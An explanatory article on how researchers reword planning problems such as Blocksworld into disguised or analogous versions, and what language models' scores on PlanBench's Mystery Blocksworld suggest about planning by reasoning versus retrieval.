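# Disguised and analogous versions of planning problems: what each tests in a language model

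## Planning problems, and two ways to change their wording

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a current situation to a desired one. Its textbook problems involve stacking blocks, solving sliding puzzles or delivering parcels by truck and aeroplane. Specialised programs called symbolic planners search through the possible actions until they find a sequence that works. Large language models such as GPT-4 or Gemini have no such search built in. They generate text piece by piece, using patterns from a very large body of writing, but they can often write a correct plan when given a description of the problem.

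A language model that gives a correct plan may have drawn on its training text, which includes worked planning problems and a great deal about how hands, blocks and trucks behave. Researchers therefore change the wording of a problem but keep its solution. A *disguise* swaps the words one for one, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" or a meaningless string. An *analogue* retells the whole problem in a new setting where the words make sense, such as one with railway wagons in place of blocks. Models have often done worse on a disguise than on the original. People disagree about what that gap means, and about whether an analogue tests the same thing. Much of the disagreement is about what each rewording changes and what it keeps, and working that out requires an exact definition of a planning problem.

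### States, actions and goals

A planning task has a start state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state in which the goal holds. In symbols, write pre(o) for the preconditions of an action o, add(o) for the facts it makes true and del(o) for the facts it makes false. The action is possible in state s only if pre(o) ⊆ s, and it then produces the state

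s[o] = (s \ del(o)) ∪ add(o).

Whatever the effects leave out stays as it was.

The standard notation for such tasks is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL task comes in two files (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). The domain file lists the types of objects, the predicates (properties and relations that can be true or false, such as "block A is on block B") and the actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the start state and the goal. The same domain file can therefore be used with any number of task files.

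Blocksworld, an old favourite of planning research, has a table, some blocks and one hand. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, print its rules in full. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty | the hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty |
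| put-down x | the hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| stack x on y | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear |
| unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty |

In PDDL, the rule for pick-up looks like this, with a question mark in front of the variable that stands for any block:

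```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (handempty))
               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (clear ?x))))
```

A block in the hand does not count as clear. Otherwise, the rules would allow stacking a block on itself.

For example, in a problem with three blocks, C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The hand cannot pick up A while C is on it, so it must first move C to the table, because putting C on B would prevent A from being stacked there. The only shortest plan is therefore: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B. After the second step, all three blocks are on the table with nothing on top of them. Even this small problem has 22 reachable states, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with the hand holding a block.

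A proposed plan can fail in two ways. "Pick up A, stack A on B" fails at the first action because A is not clear. "Unstack C from A, put down C" can be executed but does not reach the goal. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) defines a plan as valid if and only if every action in it is executable and the goal holds at the end. A program can check both conditions.

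### One instance in four wordings

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a widely used set of test problems, includes two disguised versions of Blocksworld. The deceptive disguise replaces the original terms with English words unrelated to blocks, and the random disguise replaces them with meaningless strings, such as 1jpkithdyjmlikck for pick-up. GPT-4 solved about a third of the instances in the original wording and almost none in either disguise.

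An analogue could be set in a railway yard with one engine and several dead-end sidings. The engine can enter a siding only from its open end, and it moves one wagon at a time. There are at least as many sidings as wagons, each siding has room for all the wagons, and it doesn't matter which siding a wagon stands on. On one siding, wagon C stands in front of wagon A, nearer the open end. Wagon B stands alone on another. The goal is to get A directly in front of B.

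The vocabularies line up as follows.

| Original | Deceptive disguise | Random disguise (first four characters) | Analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is clear | province x | aqcj x | x is the outermost wagon on its siding |
| x is on the table | planet x | 51nb x | x stands at the buffers |
| the hand is empty | harmony | 3cov | the engine is free |
| the hand holds x | pain x | gk5a x | the engine has x in tow |
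| x is on y | x craves y | x 4dmf y | x stands directly in front of y |
| pick-up x | attack x | 1jpk x | haul out x |
| put-down x | succumb x | 9big x | park x |
| stack x on y | overcome x from y | 2ijg x from y | push x up to y |
| unstack x from y | feast x from y | xptx x from y | draw x off y |

With these words the three-block instance and its plan become:

| | Original | Deceptive disguise | Random disguise | Analogue |
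|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty | C craves A; planet A, planet B; province B, province C; harmony | C 4dmf A; 51nb A, 51nb B; aqcj B, aqcj C; 3cov | C in front of A; A and B at the buffers; B and C outermost; engine free |
| Goal | A on B | A craves B | A 4dmf B | A in front of B |
| Step 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A | xptx C from A | draw C off A |
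| Step 2 | put down C | succumb C | 9big C | park C |
| Step 3 | pick up A | attack A | 1jpk A | haul out A |
| Step 4 | stack A on B | overcome A from B | 2ijg A from B | push A up to B |

The two disguises follow the Blocksworld rules automatically because only the names have changed, but the railway yard has to be checked against those rules. Hauling out a wagon corresponds to pick-up. The wagon must stand at the buffers with no other wagon blocking its way, and the engine must be free; afterwards the wagon is in tow and has left the siding. Parking corresponds to put-down. It requires a wagon in tow and an empty siding, which the yard always has, and it leaves the wagon at the buffers, outermost, with the engine free. Pushing A up to B corresponds to stacking. A must be in tow and B must be outermost on its siding; afterwards A is outermost and B is not, which matches how "clear" changes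 when the hand stacks one block on another. Drawing C off A corresponds to unstacking. C must be outermost and directly in front of A, and the engine must be free; afterwards C is in tow and A is outermost. A wagon in tow stands on no siding, so it is not outermost, which satisfies the clause about blocks in the hand.

Real shunting engines pull whole strings of wagons, so the rules have to limit the engine to moving one wagon at a time (the English rules of Blocksworld contain the same restriction). The facts also must not record which siding each wagon is on. If they did, three wagons, each alone at the buffers of one of three sidings, could stand in six arrangements where Blocksworld has a single state, and the two problems would no longer match.

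### What makes the four versions the same problem

Lequen, Cooper and Maris (2024), in *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models*, give an exact condition for two planning tasks to be isomorphic, that is, the same problem under different names. It calls for two one-to-one maps: φ, which pairs the facts of one task with the facts of the other, and α, which does the same for the actions. For every action o the maps must satisfy

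pre(α(o)) = φ(pre(o)), add(α(o)) = φ(add(o)), del(α(o)) = φ(del(o)),

and φ must carry the start state to the start state and the goal to the goal. Their illustration is a Rubik's cube on which every colour has given way to another, consistently, across all the faces. In the three-block instance, φ pairs off 16 facts and α pairs off 18 actions.

It follows that every plan translates. An action is possible in a state s exactly when its counterpart is possible in φ(s), because φ carries preconditions to preconditions. The resulting states correspond as well:

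φ(s[o]) = (φ(s) \ φ(del(o))) ∪ φ(add(o)) = φ(s)[α(o)].

Repeating this for each action in the plan shows that the two versions still correspond at the end, so the goal holds in both or in neither. The first equality depends on the map being one-to-one. Suppose a disguise used "province" for both "clear" and "on the table". At the start, A is on the table but not clear. In the disguise, A would be a province, and a solver could attack it immediately.

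Both the disguises and the railway yard meet the condition. A symbolic planner does not use the meanings of names, so all four versions require the same work from it. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the original and the disguises as "essentially identical" for such a program. They trace the practice of renaming to 1998, when Drew McDermott put renamed domains into the International Planning Competition to check that the entrants were general-purpose planners. The length of the shortest plan is also the same in all four versions. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) uses that length to measure a problem's structural difficulty, so on its account renaming can affect only how easily a model interprets the words.

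A wrong plan can be translated between the two vocabularies as faithfully as a right one. Valmeekam and colleagues give a four-block instance in both. A starts on B, D starts on C, and the goal is to have C on A. In the original wording, GPT-4 proposed to unstack A from B, put A down, pick up C and stack it on A. In the deceptive wording, it proposed to feast A from B, succumb A, attack C and overcome C from A. These are the same plan, which fails at the third step because D is still on C.

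Psychologists have known for decades that people can find one problem harder than another that is isomorphic to it, meaning identical in form. *Thinking With a Mouse* describes these differences in difficulty as wide, and reports an experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and a retelling of it about monsters and globes. People who could manipulate the monster version directly on a screen solved it in half the time that others needed with paper and pencil. So when a language model scores differently on two isomorphic versions, the difference depends on both the model and the wording, and it doesn't show which part of the model's work the wording made harder.

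### The fit between words and rules

A disguise and an analogue share the original problem's structure but differ in how well the ordinary meanings of their words fit the rules. The original's words support the rules. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of "picking up", which in ordinary English usually leads to "holding", so a reader could guess that effect without looking it up. The words of the railway yard also support the rules, because anyone who pictures a dead-end siding can see that the last wagon in must be the first one out. Random strings give no such support. The deceptive words suggest things that are false. In the rules, feasting on something ends a craving for something else and causes pain to the one who craved, which feasting does not normally do.

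The everyday meanings of the new words can partly fit the rules of the problem. In PlanBench's deceptive vocabulary, attacking an object ends harmony and brings pain, much as the ordinary meaning of "attack" suggests. But that meaning doesn't require the object to be a province, and it is odd that overcoming one object "from" another produces a craving. Words chosen at random will sometimes match the rules by luck. Obadinma and Zhu therefore treat random English words and random strings as the simple cases, and distinguish them from names chosen to be counterintuitive, which they train a second language model to produce.

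There is some evidence that the kind of replacement name matters. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in a logical notation, together with five moves, and asked for the resulting position. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the position exactly right in 73% of cases with the original names, 64% when random strings replaced the names, 58% with numbered placeholders such as "term1", and 52% with ordinary dictionary words. All four models had their lowest share of exact answers with dictionary words.

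The researchers argue that the real-world meanings of those words get in the way. That is plausible, but the words were neutral nouns like "chair" and "forest", so the researchers inferred the conflict from the scores rather than building it into each word choice. The task also required only working out the consequences of given moves, which is one part of planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with the placeholders than with the random strings, although the placeholders carry no more meaning. Świechowski and colleagues suspect that "term1" and "term2" are too easy to mix up. If so, part of the effect of renaming comes from how easily a model can keep the symbols apart, not from their meaning.

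### Three other choices in making a version

Researchers who reword a planning problem also decide which names to change, how much of the rules to state, and whether to change the rules. These decisions are independent of the choice between disguise and analogue, but discussions often conflate them.

Names of objects usually matter less than names of predicates and actions. Calling block A "block K" removes nothing that a solver could have used. But in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between cities, a truck named "package" would mislead. Studies also rename different things, so two studies described as renaming may have removed different amounts of help. Corrêa and colleagues replace actions, predicates and objects with random strings. Obadinma and Zhu can also replace descriptive words such as colours. Valmeekam and colleagues write that their random version changes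 the names of actions and objects, but the prompts they print use random strings for actions and predicates and call the objects "object a" and "object b".

PlanBench describes the rules at the start of every prompt. Valmeekam and colleagues contrast this with earlier tests on kitchen chores or wedding plans, which gave the model no rules, so human judges tended to give any plan that sounded right the benefit of the doubt. A disguised problem needs stated rules, because nobody could guess what has to hold before one object overcomes another. An analogous problem can state fewer, since a reader who knows railways will fill the gaps, though not always with the intended rule. Świechowski and colleagues found an example in a game called "farmers". Common sense suggests that a player who buys or grows one commodity should lose any different commodity held before, but the written rules include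 neither provision. Two Gemini models applied both anyway, and so gave positions that were wrong under the rules as written.

Even the English text of Blocksworld in PlanBench relies slightly on common knowledge. The reader has to infer that a block is no longer on the table once the hand has lifted it. The English text of the deceptive disguise states every such effect in a fixed form of words. So although the original and the disguise differ only in names in PDDL, their English versions differ in more than vocabulary.

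Changing the rules themselves produces an altered version, which is no longer isomorphic to the original. Even a small change can do this. Suppose the railway yard has only two sidings, with C and A on one and B on the other. The engine can only take a wagon from the open end of one siding and push it into the other, so the order of the wagons from one set of buffers to the other is always A, C, B. The goal requires A and B to be neighbours, so it can't be reached. Repeating the Blocksworld plan is therefore a mistake here, although the plan is correct in the full yard.

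*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) contains examples of both kinds. In its Detour task, a model first gets a map of connected rooms and then learns that one door has been locked and a new connection has opened. This altered version calls for a new route. The same paper restates the Tower of Hanoi using lists of numbers, where a number may move to the end of a list only if it is larger than every number already there. That version is isomorphic to the puzzle with pegs and discs but shares none of its surface features. It is an analogue because "number", "list" and "larger" all keep their usual meanings.

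### What researchers call these versions

The terms are not settled. "Disguise" comes from PlanBench, where Valmeekam and colleagues head their sample prompts "Deceptive Disguising" and "Randomized Disguising", although they mostly refer to obfuscation in the running text. Huang and colleagues use "obfuscated" for misleading words, while Corrêa and colleagues use it for random strings. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses "symbol anonymization" for replacing all names with arbitrary symbols while keeping the number and types of the arguments. Psychologists call a retold problem an "isomorph", which is accurate but would apply equally to a disguised one.

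"Mystery Blocksworld" is the name most likely to cause confusion. Valmeekam and colleagues use it for both of their disguises, the one with attacks and cravings and the one with random strings. Debnath and colleagues use it only for a version with uninformative symbols. A score on "Mystery Blocksworld" may therefore come from a version whose words conflict with the rules or from one whose words mean nothing, and the only way to tell is to read the prompt.

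## The view that renaming exposes reliance on familiar words

Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues at Arizona State University created Mystery Blocksworld to find out where a language model's correct plans come from. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that names such as "block", "on-table" and "pickup" connect the problem to common sense a model acquired in training, even though the prompt states the rules. A model that plans from those rules should still produce correct plans when a disguise removes the familiar words.

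GPT-4 mostly failed to solve planning problems when the names in them were changed. In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes with the original wording probably came from "pattern matching rather than reasoning (which should be robust to name change)".

Valmeekam and colleagues base their argument on dividing planning into two jobs. The first is to find out which actions are available and what each does. The second is to choose and order the actions so that every step is possible when its turn comes and no step undoes something the goal requires. Training on much of the web gives a model a lot of information about actions, so it does well at the first job, and writing a wedding plan requires little else. Blocksworld prompts list the four actions, so only the second job remains. Valmeekam and colleagues doubt that a language model can do it, because the model has no means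 of searching through combinations of actions. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, call what it does instead "approximate retrieval". Roughly, the model produces something close to the answers that accompanied similar questions in its training text, which works as long as the question looks familiar.

### McDermott's Mystery domain

The method comes from the first International Planning Competition, held in 1998 at the AIPS conference on planning systems. In *The AIPS-98 Planning Competition*, Long, Kautz and colleagues (2000) count the development of PDDL as an important step towards the contest, because it gave all five entrants one language for the problems. Even with a common language, programmers who expect a delivery problem can build in shortcuts for trucks and parcels, and their program will then do better than its general method would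 alone.

Drew McDermott collected problems from the competitors and added some of his own. One of his additions was the Mystery domain, which had, according to *AIPS Competitions*, a short history of the first two contests, "semantically useless names for objects and operators". Under the names, it was a transport problem. A plan for one of its instances includes these three steps, among others:

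1. overcome dread, excitement, lobster
2. feast excitement, lobster, baguette
3. succumb dread, excitement, baguette

Dread is a piece of cargo, excitement is a vehicle, and lobster and baguette are places. The steps load the cargo at lobster, drive to baguette and unload it there. Each step also lists either two provinces, which track the remaining fuel, or two planets, which track the free space in the vehicle. Three of the four actions in Mystery Blocksworld have the same names as McDermott's but do different things. For example, "feast" in Mystery Blocksworld lifts one block off another.

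The disguised problems made up a good part of the contest. ICAPS's official record, *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, lists two such domains, Mystery and a variant called Mprime. Contestants could adjust their programs during the first round, which lasted two or three days, but not before the second and final round. Mprime was one of the final round's three domains. The four planners in the main track each solved between 63 and 82 of its 140 first-round problems, and 52 problems went unsolved.

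Those totals cover all the domains, so they don't show how much the strange names hurt any entrant's performance. The contest could not have measured that effect anyway, because it had no version of Mystery with familiar names. Its Logistics domain used ordinary names and also concerned deliveries, but it had no limits on fuel. A planner that solved Mystery problems showed that it could do without familiar names, which was all McDermott needed. To find out how much a solver depends on the names, researchers have to give it the same instances in both wordings, as PlanBench does.

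The suspected source of the knowledge is also different. In 1998, the concern was that programmers might have written it into a planner by hand. A language model acquires it in training, and nobody can find it by reading the code, so the scores have to serve as the evidence.

### How PlanBench builds and checks a disguised problem

Valmeekam and colleagues use a generator to produce random problem instances in PDDL. The 600 Blocksworld instances have three to five blocks and shortest plans of 2 to 16 steps. Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, solves the instances. A translator then turns the PDDL into English, using a fixed template for each predicate and action, and joins the resulting sentences. For the disguised version, the templates use the substitute names.

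The standard prompt, called a one-shot prompt, contains the rules, one solved instance, and a new instance for the model to solve. A zero-shot prompt leaves out the solved instance. In the disguised version, the solved instance also uses the disguised vocabulary, so GPT-4 is given a working plan made up of the actions "feast", "succumb", "attack" and "overcome" before it attempts its own problem.

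A parser converts the reply back into PDDL, and a program called VAL checks whether the plan is valid. A valid plan passes even if it is not the shortest. In one of the printed examples, GPT-4's plan passes although it moves a block unnecessarily and takes six steps when four would be enough. A reply counts as wrong if the parser cannot extract a plan from it, so the failures include some answers in the wrong format. Valmeekam and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero.

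PlanBench also disguises Logistics, the parcel-delivery domain, for which it has 285 instances. It replaces the names of actions such as "drive" and predicates such as "in-city" with either misleading words or random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues did not publish scores for disguised Logistics in 2023. With the original wording, GPT-4 solved only 28 of 200 Logistics instances when given an example and 15 without one, so its scores could not have fallen much. The researchers also released code that applies new names to any domain, so that others can replace a disguise once models may have seen it in training.

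### GPT-4 and its predecessors

Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 600 Blocksworld instances in several kinds of prompt. These are the numbers of correct plans:

| Prompt | Original | Deceptive disguise | Random disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, example with each state written out | 214 | 54 | – |
| PDDL, one solved example | 75 | 17 | – |
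| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | – |

With one solved example in English, GPT-4 scored 34.3% in the original wording, 4.3% under the deceptive disguise and 2% under the random one. Without the example, it did as well in the original wording but lost almost all its successes under the disguises. The prompt gave the complete rules, so a system planning from them would not have needed an example.

One row of the table fits the retrieval view less well. In the third kind of prompt, the example shows the full state before and after every action and why the action is possible, and the model has to write its answer in the same way. Under the deceptive disguise, the score rose from 26 to 54 with this prompt, and with 600 instances, luck is unlikely to explain a doubling. Valmeekam and colleagues report no significant improvement, but that is true only of the original wording, where the score rose from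 206 to 214. Writing out the states seems to have made up for a small part of the help the familiar words had given.

The older models scored low even in the original wording. GPT-3.5 solved 37 instances in that wording and none in either disguise, and for most instances it replied that no solution existed. InstructGPT-3 solved 41 in the original wording and 14 out of 600 under the deceptive disguise. Valmeekam and colleagues misprint the latter as 0.23% in the PlanBench paper, but give the correct figure, 2.3%, in their other paper. InstructGPT-3 therefore kept about a third of its score, rather than almost none as the misprint implies, while GPT-4 kept about an eighth. The counts are small, but they don't suggest that the stronger model depended less on familiar words.

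Checking whether a plan is valid doesn't show how close a failed plan came, so Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that repairs faulty plans step by step. In the original wording, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 when it started from nothing, and about 20 when it started from a random plan, so GPT-4's plans were often nearly right even when they failed. Under the deceptive disguise, LPG needed 16.1 steps from GPT-4's plan, slightly more than from nothing, so the plans no longer helped.

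Feedback did not close the gap either. The researchers took 50 instances that GPT-4 had failed in each domain and allowed up to 15 new attempts, using VAL to identify the error in each plan. GPT-4 solved 41 of the 50 in ordinary Blocksworld and 35 in Logistics, but only 5 under the deceptive disguise. This is harder to explain away than the raw scores, because the feedback included the condition that each plan had broken.

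Another of their observations is weaker evidence of pattern matching than they suggest. They took the instances that InstructGPT-3 had solved, replaced the example in the prompt with a different one, and saw accuracy fall. But the model had solved every instance in that set, so changing the prompt could not have raised its accuracy.

For comparison, 39 of 50 people produced a valid plan for an ordinary Blocksworld instance after reading the same rules and an example. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test people on the disguised version, so their study does not show how much the disguise would lower human performance.

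### The inference, premise by premise

The argument can be set out as follows.

1. A system that plans from the rules in its prompt needs only the start state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of the actions.
2. Renaming changes nothing that a planner needs.
3. So a system that plans from the rules will do as well under a disguise as in the original wording.
4. GPT-4 did far worse under both disguises.
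5. So most of its success in the original wording did not come from planning from the rules. It came from patterns attached to the familiar words.

This view depends on the premise that renaming changes nothing a planner needs. The premise is provably true for a symbolic planner, which ignores what names mean. One such planner, Fast Downward, solved all 600 instances in every wording, in an average of 0.265 seconds each.

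The premise is a stronger claim when applied to a language model than to a symbolic planner. A symbolic planner receives the rules as data, but a language model has to extract them from text, so the premise holds only if that is equally easy in both wordings. Critics deny this, arguing that the disguised wording is hard to read.

Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the disguised problem together with a key that explained every predicate and action. For example, the key said that "Province object a" means that nothing is on top of block A, and that "Harmony" means that the hand is empty. The prompt suggested translating the problem into blocks, solving it there and translating the plan back. Language models are good at translation, and GPT-4 could solve about 35% of the instances in the original wording, so the researchers expected the gap between the two versions to shrink substantially if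 the model could combine translation and planning. With the key, GPT-4 solved 10% of the disguised instances.

If difficult vocabulary were the only problem, the key should have removed most of it. Translation alone could explain the result only if converting the problem into blocks and the plan back again ruined about seven in ten of the plans that GPT-4 could otherwise find, which seems like a lot for a nine-entry word list. Still, the experiment shows most directly that GPT-4 was bad at carrying out several operations in a row, and a system could have that weakness whether or not it planned by retrieval.

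The final step of the argument also conflates two possibilities. A model might remember whole or partial plans associated with talk of blocks. Or it might use common sense to understand the *rules* (a block that somebody has picked up is in the hand) and then work out an order of steps. Both models would do much worse on a disguised problem, but only the first would be retrieving its plans. The two 2023 papers contain some evidence of retrieval. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not necessarily do better on instances with short solutions. A system that searched for its plans would normally find those easier, because there is less to work out.

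### The retest of September 2024

In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues reran the same 600 instances on newer models, including OpenAI's just-released o1-preview, which produces a long chain of hidden reasoning before it answers. Where they tried prompts both with and without an example, the table gives the model's better result.

| Model | Original | Deceptive disguise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 26 |
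| GPT-4o | 213 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 21 |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

Among the ordinary models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best in the original wording, with 62.6%. None of them reached 5% under the disguise, where GPT-4, the oldest of the five in the table, still scored highest. This is better evidence for the retrieval view than GPT-4's fall alone, because ordinary models had gained more than 25 percentage points on the original problems and nothing on the same problems in other words. If the gains had come from better planning, some of them should have shown up under the disguise, unless it added a difficulty, separate from planning, that none of these models could overcome.

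Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score for the disguised version because Google's safety filter stopped its output, rating the probability of dangerous content as "medium". The prompt is about stacking blocks, but it uses words such as "attack" and "pain". In this case, at least, renaming affected the result for a reason unrelated to planning.

o1-preview did much better than earlier models, solving 97.8% of the instances in the original wording and 52.8% under the deceptive disguise. The researchers worried that the deceptive disguise might have been in the training data, so they made a new one from random strings, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those instances. They also changed the prompt format, so the drop from 52.8% can't be attributed to the names alone. The lower score was still well above those of earlier models on random strings, which were zero or close to it.

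o1-preview still did considerably worse on the disguised problems. It took about 40 seconds per instance in the original wording, 83 under the deceptive disguise and 111 under the random one. It wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible under the random disguise, and none in the original wording. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that this early version had a cap on the length of its reasoning, which may have lowered its scores. If so, the cap explains part of the gap, since disguised problems took longer.

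A solved example helped GPT-4, but o1-preview did worse with one. Under the deceptive disguise, o1-preview solved 317 instances without an example and 247 with one.

### From retrieval to "approximate reasoning"

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and their colleagues still held that ordinary language models' results on the disguised problems show "their essentially approximate retrieval nature". But they put o1 in a separate class of "large reasoning models" and described it as an approximate reasoner. They guessed that reinforcement learning had taught the model to choose useful chains of reasoning, but labelled this as speculation because OpenAI had published few details.

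They also argued that the gains were neither general nor robust, though most of their evidence comes from problems in the original wording. o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems, each needing at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with unreachable goals, it identified 27 as unsolvable and produced a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54. When random strings replaced the familiar words, it identified 16 as unsolvable.

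The researchers called o1-preview an approximate reasoner, but this does not follow from their 2023 argument that reasoning should be robust to a change of names. Its score fell by 45 percentage points under the deceptive disguise, compared with 30 for GPT-4 with an example. If a fall after renaming shows reliance on familiar words, then o1-preview relied on them too, and by the 2023 standard it was not reasoning. The researchers were persuaded by its score under the disguise, where it had few familiar words to rely on and still solved more than half of the instances. That is a reasonable ground for their conclusion, but it requires accepting that a system can reason and still do much worse when the names change. GPT-4's fall therefore does not by itself show that it was not reasoning, and the case against the older models rests on how little they could do under any disguise.

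*A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam et al., 2025), a journal article, is the researchers' latest full statement of their view. It adds similar tests of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with public weights, and much of it concerns cost. It shows that other ways of using computation when answering can do as well as o1 for the same price, and that o1 itself improves as part of a larger system. The researchers had already raised the issue of cost in September 2024, when 100 instances cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward solved them all on a personal computer for almost nothing, and its plans were guaranteed to be correct.

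Later work has supported this distinction between ordinary and reasoning models. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do better than ordinary models on both plain and Mystery Blocksworld. Corrêa and colleagues found only a modest gap in Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance between original and disguised problems.

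## The view that renaming adds a reading task to the planning task

Critics of the case against GPT-4 argue that a disguise adds a good deal of work, while the case rests on the assumption that it only takes away the help of familiar words. Before planning in Mystery Blocksworld, a reader has to learn nine new terms, keep them apart, ignore what the words usually mean and make sense of sentences that are not quite English. The reader has to keep doing all this while planning. A model that plans as well as ever could still score badly because it misread the rules or lost track of which word meant what.

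An early statement of the objection appears in a footnote to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 LessWrong essay about whether language models can reason in general. In the main text, the author treats failures on disguised block problems as the strongest evidence that larger models will not overcome the weakness. In the footnote, the author withdraws much of this claim, objecting that the disguise made the problems needlessly hard by "pushing against the grain of the English language", which is what language models know best. The examples given are "pain object", used as a statement of fact, and an object that can "feast" another object. The author adds that the version with random strings would be nearly incomprehensible to a person too, and calls for repeating the experiment with a disguise that respects English grammar.

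The PlanBench prompts support the complaint about grammar. In the original wording, every fact is a sentence, such as "the red block is clear" or "the hand is empty". In the deceptive disguise, such facts become "province object a" and "harmony", which have no verb. Of the nine terms, only "attack" and "craves" behave as they do in ordinary English. "Succumb", for example, cannot take an object, and we do not say "overcome one thing from another". A disguise could instead use normal sentences that have just as little to do with stacking, such as "object A is awake" and "object B admires object C".

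Even a low rate of reading errors can also lower scores a lot, because one wrong step makes a whole plan invalid. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an n-step plan right with probability pⁿ. The LessWrong essay mentions a model that errs on 5% of steps in a 15-step plan. That model would succeed 46% of the time, while one that errs on 1% of steps would succeed 86% of the time. So unfamiliar wording could nearly halve a score by raising the error rate from 1% to 5% per step.

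This arithmetic can explain moderate gaps, but not one as large as GPT-4's. For six-step plans, a fall from 210 correct plans out of 600 to one would mean that accuracy per step fell from about 84% to about 34%. A model that gets most steps wrong either did not understand the rules or could not use them.

Bad grammar cannot be the main cause either. PDDL puts the names in brackets and has no English sentences to garble, yet GPT-4 still lost nearly all its successes there. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a longer paper on OpenAI's o1 models, reports that the new prompt format used to test o1-preview on random strings was also PDDL, so garbled English cannot explain its lower score there either. The gap also appeared in another domain, which has more possible actions at each step, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems in the original wording and 52% in a disguised version.

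o1-preview also solved more than half of the Blocksworld instances under the deceptive disguise, odd grammar included. After that result, the author of *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* added a note saying that readers should move significantly towards the view that language models can reason in general. The objection remains relevant to the older models, but it has to rest on the vocabulary more than on the grammar.

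### Nobody knows how well people read the disguise

Both sides appeal to what people can do, but the available human data support neither side's claim. Critics say that the disguised prompts would confuse a person, and Valmeekam and colleagues say that real reasoning should still work when the names change.

Valmeekam and colleagues gave each of 50 people an ordinary Blocksworld instance picked at random from the models' test set, and 39 solved it. The participants first wrote a plan in their own words, then translated it by choosing the closest actions from a list so that a program could check it. They earned a bonus for a valid plan. Of the 39 who succeeded, 35 found a shortest plan. The 11 who failed all wrote plans containing a step that was impossible at that point in the plan. In a second study by the same researchers, 39 of 49 people working without help succeeded, so a success rate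 of just under 80% looks dependable.

All these people worked on the undisguised version, with blocks, a table and a hand. Neither Debnath and colleagues nor Obadinma and Zhu, who published renaming experiments in late 2026, report any human participants. The LessWrong author's remark about incomprehensible prompts is therefore a guess. It may well be right, because people find some retellings of the Tower of Hanoi much harder than others.

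Testing people on the disguised problems would help show whether reasoning should be expected to survive renaming. If most people still found valid plans, only more slowly, that expectation would be reasonable, and GPT-4's failure would be stronger evidence that it does not reason about blocks. If people failed nearly as often as GPT-4, the same standard would imply that people do not reason about blocks either, and it should be rejected.

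Such a study would also have to account for note-taking. The researchers advised their participants to have a pen and paper ready, and anyone given the disguised problem could write "province = clear" in the margin and draw the stacks. The prompt without an example instructed GPT-4 to give only the actions in the plan, which left it no room for notes. Having GPT-4 write out every state helped it much more under the deceptive disguise than in the original wording, which makes sense if part of the difficulty was keeping track of the vocabulary.

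### Renaming a quarter of the words at a time

In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues measured the effect of partial disguise on 40 Blocksworld instances. They replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the predicate and action names with meaningless tokens, consistently in the rules and the problem. The instances were fairly easy, drawn from a pool in which no shortest plan had more than ten actions and half had four or fewer. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the complete PDDL files without a solved example and prompted it to think through the state changes before giving its plan.

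| Names replaced | Valid plans | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 0% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 0% |

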